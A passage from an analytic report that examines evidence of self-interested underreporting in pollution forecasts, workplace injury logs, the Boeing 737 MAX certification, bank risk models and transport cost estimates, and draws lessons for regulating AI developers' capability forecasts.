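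Even so, a penalty on this scale may not deter a company that thinks only about money. If a company gains $70 million by staying silent and pays $100 million if it is caught, it comes out ahead unless the chance of getting caught is above 70%. Adding the $20 million for local air quality lowers that threshold to about 58%. EPA first accused EES Coke six years after the 2014 forecast, and the penalty came more than five years after that.

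Both cases involve the same corporate group, and EPA chose which forecasts to challenge. They show that a plant can get a low figure through a questionable judgement and that a low forecast can turn out badly wrong, but not how often plants forecast too low. Finding that out would require comparing forecasts with later emissions at many plants, including those that EPA never sued.

### Auditors who worked for the plants

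The other studies of pollution reporting mostly cover past emissions. Reporting these is more like testing a finished AI model than forecasting the next one. But there are many more reports than forecasts, and in one case researchers changed the incentives and observed the effect on the reported figures.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran this experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Many industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client.

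The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half stayed in the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a separate team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Economists call this kind of unnatural clustering on the favorable side of a threshold "bunching." An auditor inventing a reading had no reason to go much below the limit, since a figure slightly under it satisfied the regulator and looked more believable. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while the separate team found that 59% did.

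The new arrangements made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

This is the strongest evidence in the pollution literature that money biases figures. The researchers assigned plants to the new system at random, so differences between the plants can't explain why the reports changed. The chimneys, instruments and legal limits were the same in both groups. The researchers introduced most of the reforms together, so it is harder to tell which had the largest effect.

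Outside testing of AI models has a lot in common with the old system in Gujarat, since the developer usually decides who gets access and on what terms. The comparison isn't exact, because some AI testers are nonprofits or government institutes, and none of the evidence here shows that they have falsified a result. The Gujarat auditors also measured a physical quantity, so a second team could prove them wrong by measuring it again.

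### Low figures without dishonesty

Other researchers have found that some reported emissions were too low but could not show why. The US Toxics Release Inventory is a public list of the chemicals that plants release each year. The plants supply the figures themselves and can often estimate them instead of measuring.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared these reports with readings from EPA's air monitors. It found that when plants reported large falls in their emissions, the monitors did not always show similar falls in the air nearby. A monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and other factories, and wind can carry a plant's emissions away from the monitor, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a particular plant misreported.

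They also checked the first digits of the figures. In many large collections of real quantities, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. The monitor readings roughly followed this pattern, but the plants' reports for lead and nitric acid did not. Invented numbers often break the pattern, but so can rounded estimates. An investigator can therefore use the test to decide where to look, but not to establish a motive.

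An honest method can still produce a badly wrong estimate, as it did for methane. Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues (2024), in *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements*, used aerial surveys of six American oil and gas regions to estimate that about 3% of the gas produced there escaped into the air, roughly three times the figure in the US government's inventory. The share ranged from 0.75% to 9.63% across the regions.

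Most of the difference probably comes from how the government calculates its inventory. It mostly counts pieces of equipment and multiplies the counts by emission factors, which are average leak rates from earlier measurements. But in 11 of the 15 surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites accounted for at least half of all well-site emissions. If the earlier measurements missed those sites, the average leak rates will be too low, even if everyone involved was careful.

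Suppose a region has 1,000 wells, of which 990 leak 1 kilogram an hour and 10 leak 200. The true average is about 3 kilograms an hour. An inspector who measures 50 wells at random has a 60% chance of missing all ten big leaks and reporting an average of 1. If the sample includes one big leak, the inspector will report about 5, which is too high. The method is right on average over many samples, but most inspectors will report a figure that is much too low.

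An honest AI forecaster could have a similarly lopsided record. If capabilities mostly improve slowly but occasionally jump, a forecaster who extends the recent trend will predict slightly too much progress in most years and far too little in years with a jump. A forecaster who allows for a jump every year will have the opposite record.

The oil companies also had a commercial reason to find the leaks, since Sherwin and colleagues valued the escaping gas at about $1 billion a year. They could still have had a motive to underreport, because finding and fixing leaks costs money and high emissions can lead to regulation. But the value of the lost gas makes dishonesty less likely to explain the whole gap.

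The gap was much larger in Canada's oil sands. In *Total organic carbon measurements reveal major gaps in petrochemical emissions reporting*, He, Ditto and colleagues (2024) used an aircraft to measure all the carbon-containing gases from the facilities except the usual greenhouse gases. Their totals were 20 to 64 times what the industry had reported. They calculated that the facilities emitted about as much of this organic carbon as all other human sources in Canada combined.

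Most of the missing carbon was in heavier compounds that evaporate less easily than the ones companies normally report. A company could therefore have followed the reporting rules and still left out most of its organic emissions. The aircraft measurements can't show whether anyone in the industry knew how much the rules missed.

The size of a gap is therefore a poor guide to its cause. The oil sands figures were off by a factor of up to 64, mostly because they excluded some compounds. The auditors in Gujarat moved readings only from somewhat above the limit to just below it, but the experiment shows that incentives caused them to do so.

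### What carries over to AI

A regulator can measure a plant's emissions years after the forecast, and the plant can't do much to hide them. AI capabilities have no equivalent measurement, since developers run most of the tests themselves and a low score may only reflect weak testing. A rule enforced only after the outcome is known, as under Pruitt's policy, is much weaker if the company also measures the outcome.

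The UK's AI Security Institute comes closest to the second team in Gujarat, since it runs its own tests and doesn't depend on developers' fees. But it needs access to a model, and it can only test models that already exist. It could have shown that a forecast about Claude Mythos Preview was wrong, but only after Anthropic had finished training it.

Bunching would also be hard to find in AI forecasts. It was visible in Gujarat because hundreds of plants reported against the same limit. Far fewer companies forecast AI capabilities, and each sets its own thresholds. If three developers each forecast a score slightly below their own thresholds, that might be deliberate or a coincidence.

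The demand growth exclusion is the part of New Source Review that applies most directly to AI forecasts. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up research has a similar test, because research automation must account for a substantial part of the acceleration. A developer that expects its progress to double but attributes most of the gain to new chips has not met the threshold, just as DTE avoided a permit by attributing its extra emissions to demand. EPA could rerun DTE's model and look up how often the unit had broken down. An outsider would find it harder to challenge how an AI company divides up its gain, because no such records exist for progress without AI.

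Anthropic used this room for judgement in the opposite direction from DTE when it declared the threshold met in November 2026. A developer that wanted to avoid the duties could have looked at similar evidence and attributed more of the progress to chips.

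## Workplace and aircraft safety records

American employers record their own workplace injuries, and the government uses those records to choose which workplaces to inspect. Like most pollution reports, these records describe the past, but many thousands of workplaces report under the same rules, and researchers have compared their reports with outside counts. The training decision for Boeing's 737 MAX involves only one company, but in that case a judgement made in advance determined whether an expensive requirement applied.

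### From the log to the inspection list

Employers with more than ten workers must keep an injury log, unless their industry has few injuries. They must record an injury if the worker misses work, moves to lighter duties or another job, loses consciousness, or needs more than first aid. They don't have to record a cut that only needs a bandage.

Many employers send a yearly summary of the log to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects workplaces. OSHA uses it to calculate the DART rate, the number of cases involving days away, restricted duties or a job transfer for every 100 full-time workers. A factory with 60 full-time workers and five such cases has a rate of 8.3. If a doctor decides that one of the five needed only first aid, the rate falls to 6.7. OSHA set its main cutoff for factories at 8 one year, so that decision would have taken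 the factory off the priority list.

The current targeting plan, OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), still selects workplaces with high rates, along with those whose rates were already high and kept rising. It also selects random samples of workplaces that reported low rates, to check that the data are reliable, and of employers that sent no data, so that they can't count on avoiding inspection by not reporting. The previous version led to 652 inspections from April 2023 to December 2024.

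### Counting the injuries that the log misses

Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, matched records from six states for 1998 to 2001. They compared the official Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) survey, which draws on employers' logs, with workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured workers. They counted only injuries that kept someone off work for more than three days, or seven in New Mexico.

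The method comes from wildlife biology, where researchers tag some animals, release them and count how many turn up in a second catch. The Oregon figures show how it works.

| Oregon injuries | In workers' compensation | Not in workers' compensation |
|---|---|---|
| In the BLS survey | 59,499 | 16,479 |
| Not in the BLS survey | 47,086 | 13,042 (estimated) |

Among injuries in the survey, workers' compensation missed about 28 for every 100 it recorded. If it missed injuries outside the survey at the same rate, about 13,000 appeared in neither source. Oregon would then have had about 136,000 injuries, and the survey would have recorded 56% of them.

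Across the six states, after adjustment for differences between workers and employers, the survey caught between 51% and 76% of injuries. It missed almost 340,000 in all. These figures probably understate the problem, because the method assumes that the two sources miss injuries independently. In some workplaces the same person fills in both forms, and an injury that the worker never mentions will rarely reach either. When Boden and Ozonoff assumed a strong link between the sources, the number missed rose to more than 610,000.

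Boden and Ozonoff say they don't know the main reasons for the undercount. Employers may fear that a high injury rate will bring an inspection. Whoever keeps the log may not know the rules, and some injuries come to light only after the employer has returned the survey. Some employers wrongly assume that injuries that don't qualify for compensation don't belong in the log. The size of the undercount is also in dispute. *Examining evidence on whether BLS undercounts workplace injuries and illnesses* (2008), published in the bureau's own journal, reports research estimates from 20% to 70% of all cases, as well as research that disagrees with them.

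Workers' compensation records included more injuries than the survey in five of the six states, even though claims can raise an employer's premiums and a log entry has no direct cost. A likely reason is that injured workers lose money if they don't file a claim, but have no reason to check the log because a missing entry costs them nothing. A record may be more complete when a high count benefits someone other than the party that pays for it.

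### Pressure on doctors and workers

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, surveyed doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who specialise in treating workers. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) reports that 53% had experienced pressure from company officials to play down injuries or illnesses. More than a third said officials or workers had asked them for inadequate treatment that would keep an injury out of the log. One practitioner described a manager who took an injured worker from provider to provider until one certified that first aid was enough.

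People GAO interviewed gave two main reasons why employers might want to record fewer injuries. Workers' compensation premiums rise with injury rates, and in industries such as construction, a company with a high rate can lose contracts.

Workers also kept injuries out of the record, and 47% of the practitioners had experienced pressure from them. Two-thirds had seen workers who feared discipline for reporting an injury. Half knew of workplaces with safety incentive programmes, which reward staff when few injuries are logged, so colleagues may lose a prize if a worker reports one. Most practitioners thought these programmes encouraged safe work, but more than three-quarters also thought they sometimes led workers not to report injuries. A case study, *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace*, found that workers also stayed quiet because they thought pain was a normal part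 of the job, or because managers had done little about earlier reports.

The survey is good evidence that pressure was common, but it doesn't measure how many entries were false. A practitioner pressed once by a single manager would count towards the 53%. Only 15% thought the pressure had a major effect on the accuracy of the records, and 41% thought that company officials' misunderstanding of the rules had some effect. Most of the pressure was to understate injuries, since few employers have a reason to exaggerate them.

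OSHA was badly placed to notice underreporting. Each year it audited the records of about 250 of some 130,000 workplaces. A contractor that analysed the audits found the records more than 90% accurate, which seems much better than Boden and Ozonoff's estimates. But almost everything the auditors read came from the employer, and they interviewed workers in only about half of the audits, about two years after the injuries, when many workers had left or forgotten the details. OSHA agreed to make interviews compulsory and to do the audits sooner.

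### Two tests of the inspection incentive

OSHA began checking injury logs on site in 1981. According to the Cato Institute (1991), it did not inspect firms whose rate of accidents causing lost workdays was below the national average. This rule gave employers an obvious target. Ruser and Smith (1988), in *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries*, compared how reported rates changed after 1981 in states and industries that used records checks and in those that did not, using 3,059 plants that OSHA had not inspected.

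Ruser and Smith found that reported injury rates fell by 5% to 14% among plants that might face a records check, other things being equal. Some of these plants may have become safer to avoid an inspection, which would also lower the rate. OSHA later dropped the procedure, partly because it worried that firms were underreporting.

The second test found no such effect. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, used 154,808 pairs of reports from 61,702 workplaces to study the targeting plan that OSHA introduced in 1999. They estimated that an inspection cut the DART rate by about 20% in the following calendar year. Because employers report that rate themselves, Li and Singleton had to check whether employers were manipulating it.

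Li and Singleton found no bunching of reports just below the cutoff, which would be expected if employers were adjusting their figures to avoid inspection. The number of workplaces changed smoothly across the cutoff, and those just above it resembled those just below it in industry, union activity and past inspections. When inspectors returned to workplaces within a year, they cited 0.32% of those above the cutoff for record-keeping violations and 0.35% of those below it.

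This careful null result from a large sample is evidence against the idea that firms always understate a figure when crossing a threshold would hurt them. But the employers could hardly have aimed at the cutoff, because OSHA set it after they had reported. For example, employers reported their 2002 injuries in 2003, and the inspections based on those figures began in April 2004. OSHA sometimes kept the same cutoff for several years, so some employers could have guessed it, but the test pooled all the years together.

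Employers also had little reason to try. Crossing the main cutoff raised the chance of a planned inspection by about 23 percentage points, and inspections led to an average of $6,156 in penalties. So crossing it added about $1,400 in expected fines, plus the cost of fixing whatever the inspector found.

A bunching test also can't detect underreporting unrelated to the cutoff. If every employer left out a quarter of its injuries to keep premiums down, the reported rates would all be lower but still change smoothly across the cutoff. So Li and Singleton's result is compatible with the large undercount that Boden and Ozonoff found.

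The two tests differ most in whether employers knew the target. In the 1980s the target was the national average, which was public, while OSHA usually set the later cutoffs after it had the data. AI developers are more like the employers of the 1980s, because they know their thresholds in advance. A regulator could copy the later plan by choosing which forecasts to examine only after receiving them all, and by checking a few low ones at random.

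### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is an updated version of an airliner that many pilots already flew. Before airlines could use it, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide how much extra training those pilots needed, based on how much the new aircraft differed from the old one. The FAA's training levels run from A, which is self-study, to E, which requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing wanted no more than Level B, a short computer course, because simulator time is expensive and takes pilots away from their work.

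The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, published in September 2020, describes a contract in which Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest's first order, in December 2011, was for 150 aircraft, so a finding that the MAX was different enough to require the training would have cost Boeing $150 million on that order alone.

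One difference was MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. The committee found that Boeing employees had discussed in 2013 how presenting MCAS as a new function might mean more certification work and training. They proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.

Boeing also had to rate how dangerous it would be if MCAS switched on by mistake. The scale runs from minor through major and hazardous to catastrophic, and a higher rating brings stricter design requirements. Boeing rated the failure "major" in normal flight, assuming pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing did not share this with the FAA. Boeing also let MCAS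 act on a reading from a single sensor.

In 2016 Boeing changed MCAS so that it could operate at low speeds and move the tail about four times as far. That August, the FAA group responsible for training requirements provisionally accepted Level B training, believing that MCAS worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 found it operating at low speed in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His earlier account may therefore have been an honest error, but he did not correct it, and in January 2017 he reminded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Another Boeing email that year, about a possible simulator requirement, read "Boeing will not allow that to happen."

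Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required simulator training.

### What the FAA could see

The FAA could examine the design documents and fly the aircraft, but it left much of the certification work to employees whom it had authorised to act on its behalf but whom Boeing paid. The House committee found cases in which these employees knew of problems and did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported perceiving undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

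The FAA also failed to share information between its own offices. According to the Justice Department's January 2021 agreement with Boeing, other Boeing employees had told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the wider role of MCAS, but its training group did not know. A regulator that received an AI developer's forecast in one office and its test results in another could make the same mistake.

Under the agreement, Boeing accepted responsibility for deceiving the training group and committed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines and the families of the dead. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, which only matched the estimated saving from avoiding simulator training. Boeing's total losses were far larger, but most resulted from the crashes, and people deciding on a training level probably did not factor those in.

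The two investigations reached different conclusions about who was to blame. The Justice Department attributed the deception to two technical pilots and said senior management had not facilitated it, while the House committee described a culture of concealment and pressure to compete with Airbus. Prosecutors later charged the chief technical pilot with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

### When the expert works for the payer

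In both industries, the people who know the most work for the company that loses money if the reported figure is high. The person who keeps the injury log is an employee, and the clinic that treats the injury often depends on the employer for business. Boeing's technical pilots worked for Boeing, as did the people who checked its work for the FAA. The record could come out low without most of them lying. A company doctor can choose the milder of two reasonable treatments, and an engineer can assume that the pilot will be alert.

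Outsiders helped correct the record only when they had both a reason to do so and some information. Injured workers had both, and filed insurance claims that researchers could count. Airlines had a reason not to, because they also saved money when the FAA required less training. Pilots would have wanted to know about MCAS, but they did not know it existed. An AI developer's customers may be more like the airlines if stricter duties would delay a model or limit what they can do with it.

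The MAX is a single case, though, and it is famous because it failed. The crashes led investigators to collect about 600,000 pages of records, but they have no such reason to read the internal messages of a manufacturer whose aircraft has flown safely for twenty years. Other manufacturers may have pushed just as hard for light training and been right that pilots didn't need more. Like the DTE cases, the MAX can't show how often companies' assessments of their own products are too low.

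## Bank risk models, public works budgets and compliance costs

Banks forecast whether their borrowers will repay, and those forecasts help determine how much capital the banks must hold. Capital is money from shareholders and past profits, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Monroe overhaul and the 737 MAX each involved one company's judgement, but banks make hundreds of thousands of these forecasts and know within a year which borrowers defaulted, so researchers can test whether the errors tend to save the bank money.

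### One loan of €100

Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could calculate the capital it needed for company loans in two ways. Almost no German companies had an outside credit rating, and for unrated borrowers the standard approach required €8 of capital on an unsecured loan of €100, whatever the bank thought of the borrower. Under the model-based approach, the bank estimated the chance that the borrower would default within a year, and a formula turned that estimate into a capital requirement. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) works through a typical case.

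| Estimated chance of default | Capital on a €100 loan |
|---|---|
| 0.38% | €5.19 |
| 0.49% | €5.85 |
| 0.54% | €6.09 |

Two analysts could easily disagree about whether a company belongs in the top row or the bottom one. Among 1,000 such companies, the lower estimate implies about four defaults a year and the higher one about five. But on €10 billion of similar loans, the lower estimate saves the bank about €90 million of capital, which it can use to support more lending.

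### German banks with two sets of loans

Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied adopted the model-based approach, and they were mostly the largest. Supervisors approved their models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard rule. The bank estimated the chance of default for both, but the estimate affected its capital requirement only for the loans under its own models.

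The table shows averages for these 45 banks from 2008 to 2012.

| Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 2.6% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| Bank's own models | 1.8% | 2.6% | 8.8% |

The banks predicted far too few defaults where a low prediction reduced the capital they had to hold, and they did so every year, through both a recession and a recovery. Where predictions didn't affect required capital, they predicted slightly too many.

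The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of company, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates that different banks made for the same company in the same year. Banks whose loan fell under their own models estimated a chance of default 22% to 29% lower than banks whose loan fell under the standard rule. Poor modelling doesn't explain this well, because the approved models were slightly better at identifying which borrowers would default.

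Interest rates are the best evidence that banks knew they were understating risk. Banks charged more for the loans they reported as safer, which makes little sense if they believed their reports. But Behn and colleagues could work out interest rates for only about 12,000 of nearly 300,000 loan records, and a bank may also charge more because it faces little competition.

When a portfolio moved to the bank's own models, the risk estimates for existing borrowers did not fall, and supervisors would probably have noticed if they had. The underestimates were concentrated in new loans. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, but suggest that they may have stopped recording unfavourable information that was a matter of judgement, such as doubts about a company's managers. This would lower the estimates without any identifiable lie, much as leaving out tools a developer hasn't finished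 building would lower a capability forecast.

The winner's curse is a more innocent explanation for low risk estimates. Suppose a company has a 0.5% chance of default, and three banks honestly estimate it at 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.6%. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the best terms and win the loan. Only its estimate enters the official register, so the recorded estimates will be too low on average.

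Behn and colleagues accept that this may be part of the explanation, but reply that a bank that had won a loan because it sincerely thought the borrower safe would not have charged extra interest. Whatever the cause, if the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

Supervisors had approved all of these models, but they had hundreds to check, usually examined them one at a time, and did not see the interest rates. Regulators later agreed on an "output floor", which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement below the standard one.

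### Several estimates for one borrower

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each reports its own estimate of the borrower's chance of default to regulators. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the estimates of 15 large banks for the same borrowers between 2010 and 2013. On average, the lowest bank's estimates were 25% below the median for the same loan, and the highest bank's were 69% above it.

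Disagreement between banks doesn't by itself prove a motive, but the banks that were shorter on capital gave lower estimates of the chance of default. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower, which is a tenth of the estimate for a typical borrower with a 0.7% chance of default.

Plosser and Santos looked at changes within each bank over time and found that the same bank gave lower risk estimates when it had less capital. This makes it less likely that the pattern arises only because banks with little capital are more relaxed about risk. The link was also stronger among banks that had arranged the loan themselves. Arrangers usually have to keep a share of the loan, so the pattern is harder to explain by low-capital banks joining only the loans they thought unusually safe. Low-capital banks' estimates also predicted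 the interest they charged less well. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), the published version, reports the same main results.

They compared banks with each other and not with later defaults, so a bank below the median could have been the accurate one. The German study avoids this problem because it includes data on later defaults.

Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found less of a pattern among nine large American banks. Only a few gave default estimates consistently above or below the median. Many did differ consistently on how much they would lose if a borrower defaulted, which had a significant effect on their capital requirements. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, link disagreement between lenders to differences in credit models and private information as well as to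 incentives.

### Trading losses when capital is short

Banks also hold capital against losses on the shares, bonds and other assets they trade. They measure this risk with a figure called value at risk, the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. If a bank's losses exceed the figure much more often than that, the figure was too low.

The rules penalize a bank for understating its risk, but understating it can still reduce the capital the bank must hold. Suppose a bank's honest estimate of its ten-day risk is $30 million. The rules multiply that by three, so it must hold $90 million. If it reports $20 million instead, it must hold $60 million. If its losses exceed the reported figure too often over a year, the multiplier rises, but to no more than four, so the bank would hold at most $80 million. A bank that understates its risk by more than a quarter therefore holds less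 capital than an honest one even after the maximum increase, although it can also expect closer supervision.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined 497 quarterly reports from large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so if a bank reports its 99% value-at-risk accurately, its losses should exceed that figure about 0.63 times a quarter. The average over the whole sample was 0.54, close to the expected rate, but it was 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 between 2007 and 2009. The banks overstated their risk in calm years and badly understated it during the crisis.

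A crisis could push even an honest bank's losses above its reported risk figure, so Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own record and with other banks in the same quarter. After a fairly ordinary fall in a bank's capital (one standard deviation), its losses exceeded its reported figure about 1.17 more times in the next quarter. A generally bad risk model wouldn't produce this pattern, because it would be just as bad when the bank had plenty of capital.

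They also used a jump in the penalty. A bank whose losses exceed its figure up to four times in a year faces no penalty, but a fifth miss brings closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier. Banks that have already crossed that line have less to lose from another miss. Banks just over the line had almost five times as many misses in the following quarter as banks just under it. This is good evidence if banks with five misses have models about as good as those of banks with four, which is plausible, but bad luck in a particular market can also last more than one quarter.

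The banks probably lowered their reported risk through their choice of assumptions. When a bank was short of capital, its reported risk followed recent swings in the stock market less closely. In separate data they collected by hand, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with little capital chose less conservative modelling methods.

The timing of the penalty helps explain why banks understated risk more in bad times. A bank that understates its risk saves capital now, when capital is expensive, and pays the penalty later, when capital may be cheap again. In the earlier model of whether a developer declares, C is high today and F arrives after the pressure has passed. An AI developer that expects to be much richer or further ahead in a year has the same reason to delay the cost, so a fixed fine deters it least when it has the strongest incentive to understate.

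### Transport projects that cost more than promised

A low cost estimate helps a new railway or bridge win approval. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2002) compared estimated and actual construction costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion. They used the estimates available at the time of the decision to build, and adjusted for inflation. The actual cost was higher than the estimate in 86% of projects.

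| Type of project | Average overrun |
|---|---|
| Rail | 45% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% |
| Roads | 20% |
| All 258 projects | 28% |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that the best explanation for cost overruns is lying. They argue that honest errors would fall on both sides of zero, and that estimates would improve as forecasters gained experience. Instead, overruns were about as large at the end of the twentieth century as 70 years earlier. They also rely on interviews by Martin Wachs, in which American planners, engineers and economists said they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. Still, they say they have not conclusively proved that lying is the main cause, which would require interviewing many more forecasters.

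Promoters object that the finished project often differs from the one they priced. For example, the Los Angeles Blue Line gained safer crossings, better pavements and new fences after its first estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that promoters often leave out safety and environmental costs because a cheaper plan is easier to get approved, then add them once the project is under way. Both explanations can apply to the same project, and the final cost doesn't show whether anyone foresaw the additions.

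The Channel tunnel's 1987 prospectus described 10% as a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs, but the tunnel cost twice the forecast. The estimate assumed no delays, design changes, disputes or trouble with the geology. Any one of those assumptions might have held, but it was very unlikely that all of them would.

### Optimism and selection

An honest forecaster could make the same mistake as the tunnel's promoters. Suppose a project faces ten separate risks, each with a 20% chance of adding 10% to the cost. Each risk will probably not happen, so a forecaster who plans for the most likely outcome of each will leave out all ten. But the chance that none of them happens is only about 11%, so about 89% of such projects will run over budget. The average overrun across all projects, including those that stay on budget, will be 20%. These figures are fairly close to those for real projects.

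Flyvbjerg and colleagues reject optimism as the main cause of underestimated costs because a whole profession would not stay optimistic for 70 years. The argument is fair, but it assumes that forecasters get useful feedback. Someone who estimates a tunnel's cost may have changed jobs by the time it opens, and can blame the overrun on unusual rock. Large AI training runs finish much sooner than tunnels, so developers have less excuse for repeating an error.

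Selection is another explanation for cost underestimates, one that Flyvbjerg and colleagues don't examine. Suppose a government can afford one of five railway lines, each of which would cost $100 million. Its engineers are honest, and each estimate is equally likely to be $80 million, $100 million or $120 million. The government builds the line with the lowest estimate, which is probably too low.

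At least one of the five estimates will be $80 million about 87% of the time, so 87% of the lines the government builds will run over. The average overrun across all the lines it builds will be about 22%. This happens without anyone lying or being optimistic, through the same winner's curse that affects loans. The bias would also last for 70 years, because each engineer's estimates are right on average once the unbuilt lines are included.

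Governments don't choose projects purely on cost, so selection is probably weaker in practice than in this example. Selection also can't explain why planners told Wachs that they had changed their figures. But it does weaken the argument that honest errors must centre on zero, because that applies to all estimates taken together, not necessarily to those for projects that were built.

Selection could also explain why cost estimates were more accurate for roads than for rail. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that American states get most of their road money by formula, so road planners have less reason to make a project look cheap, while rail projects must win votes or grants. But a contest for money also favors the proposals with the lowest estimates, honest or not, so comparing roads with rail can't separate deception from selection.

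An AI regulator could easily be misled in the same way if it checked only the models that developers forecast would stay below a threshold. Every miss it found would be a forecast that was too low, because such a forecast fails only if the model crosses the threshold. To learn whether developers tend to forecast too low, the regulator would also have to check the models that they forecast would cross the threshold, and count how many fell short.

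### When a high figure pays

If incentives cause the errors, the same people should overstate a figure when a high one helps them. One planner Wachs interviewed admitted repeatedly lowering a project's estimated cost and raising its estimated ridership to please an elected official who wanted the project to start. Ordinary incompetence would not explain why the two figures moved in opposite directions, each of which helped the project. This is only one planner's account, though, and Wachs called most of his evidence circumstantial.

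Companies that oppose a new rule are in a similar position, because a high cost estimate helps them argue against it. Suppose a rule would bring $300 million in benefits and cost the industry $200 million. If the industry persuades legislators that the cost is $400 million, the rule's costs will appear to exceed its benefits. Legislators may find the figure hard to check, since the companies know their own costs best.

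Companies can also overestimate compliance costs honestly. They base their forecasts on methods they already know, but once a rule takes effect, they have a reason to look for cheaper ones, and their suppliers compete to provide them. A final cost of half the forecast could therefore reflect exaggeration, the discovery of cheaper methods, or both.

A researcher could partly separate the effect of motive from that of cheaper technology by comparing the industry's estimate with the regulator's estimate for the same rule. A regulator that wants the rule has no reason to exaggerate its cost. If both estimates exceed the actual cost by about the same amount, cheaper technology is the more likely explanation. If the industry's estimate is much further off, motive becomes more plausible. Where companies trade pollution permits, the market price also shows roughly what it costs to cut one more ton,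 so researchers don't have to rely on either side's estimates.

Legislators are more likely to pass a rule if its estimated cost is low, so underestimates should be more common among rules that pass than among all proposed rules. If researchers found that industry estimates were mostly too high even for rules that passed, that would be stronger evidence of exaggeration than if those rules were a random sample of proposals.

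An AI developer that wants to avoid regulation could have a reason to overstate its compliance costs to legislators and understate its capabilities to the regulator. While a bill is under debate, a high cost estimate makes the bill less likely to pass. Once the bill becomes law, a low forecast of the developer's next model's abilities makes the law's duties less likely to apply.

### Whether larger gains bring larger errors

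The bank studies can test this because some banks gain more than others from the same low estimate. Behn and colleagues found that banks gave lower estimates for the same company in the same year if they had less capital or depended more on lending for their income. In the trading data, low capital had a stronger effect at banks with larger trading businesses, and after a fall in the bank's share price, when raising new capital is harder. Plosser and Santos found a stronger effect for loans that made up more of the bank's portfolio, and for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less.

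These results fit a motive to understate much better than they fit honest error, though not all of the tests were as clear. Behn and colleagues found that the larger banks in their sample understated less, and suggest this may be because large banks have other ways to reduce their capital.

Two of the research teams also drew opposite predictions from the same fact. In the capital formula, a small cut in the estimate saves much more capital for a very safe borrower than for a risky one. Behn and colleagues therefore expected banks to understate risk most for safe borrowers, and found that they did. Plosser and Santos expected larger cuts for risky borrowers, because a bank must cut their estimates by more to save the same amount of capital, and found that pattern in their data.

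Both findings can be true, because the German result concerns proportions and the American one concerns percentage points. Cutting 0.4% to 0.2% is a larger proportional change than cutting 4% to 3%, but a smaller change in points. Still, if a theory of incentives can predict either pattern, finding one of them supports the theory only modestly.

The most dramatic German figure also needs some caution. Among the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the average predicted chance of default was 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. Some loans will land in this group because a bank underestimated their risk, so even random errors would push the group's defaults above the prediction. Random errors would also push defaults in the riskiest group below the prediction, but actual defaults there were about 1.2 times the prediction. When Behn and colleagues compared estimates for the same companies, the understatement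 was only about 7% larger for fairly safe companies than for fairly risky ones.

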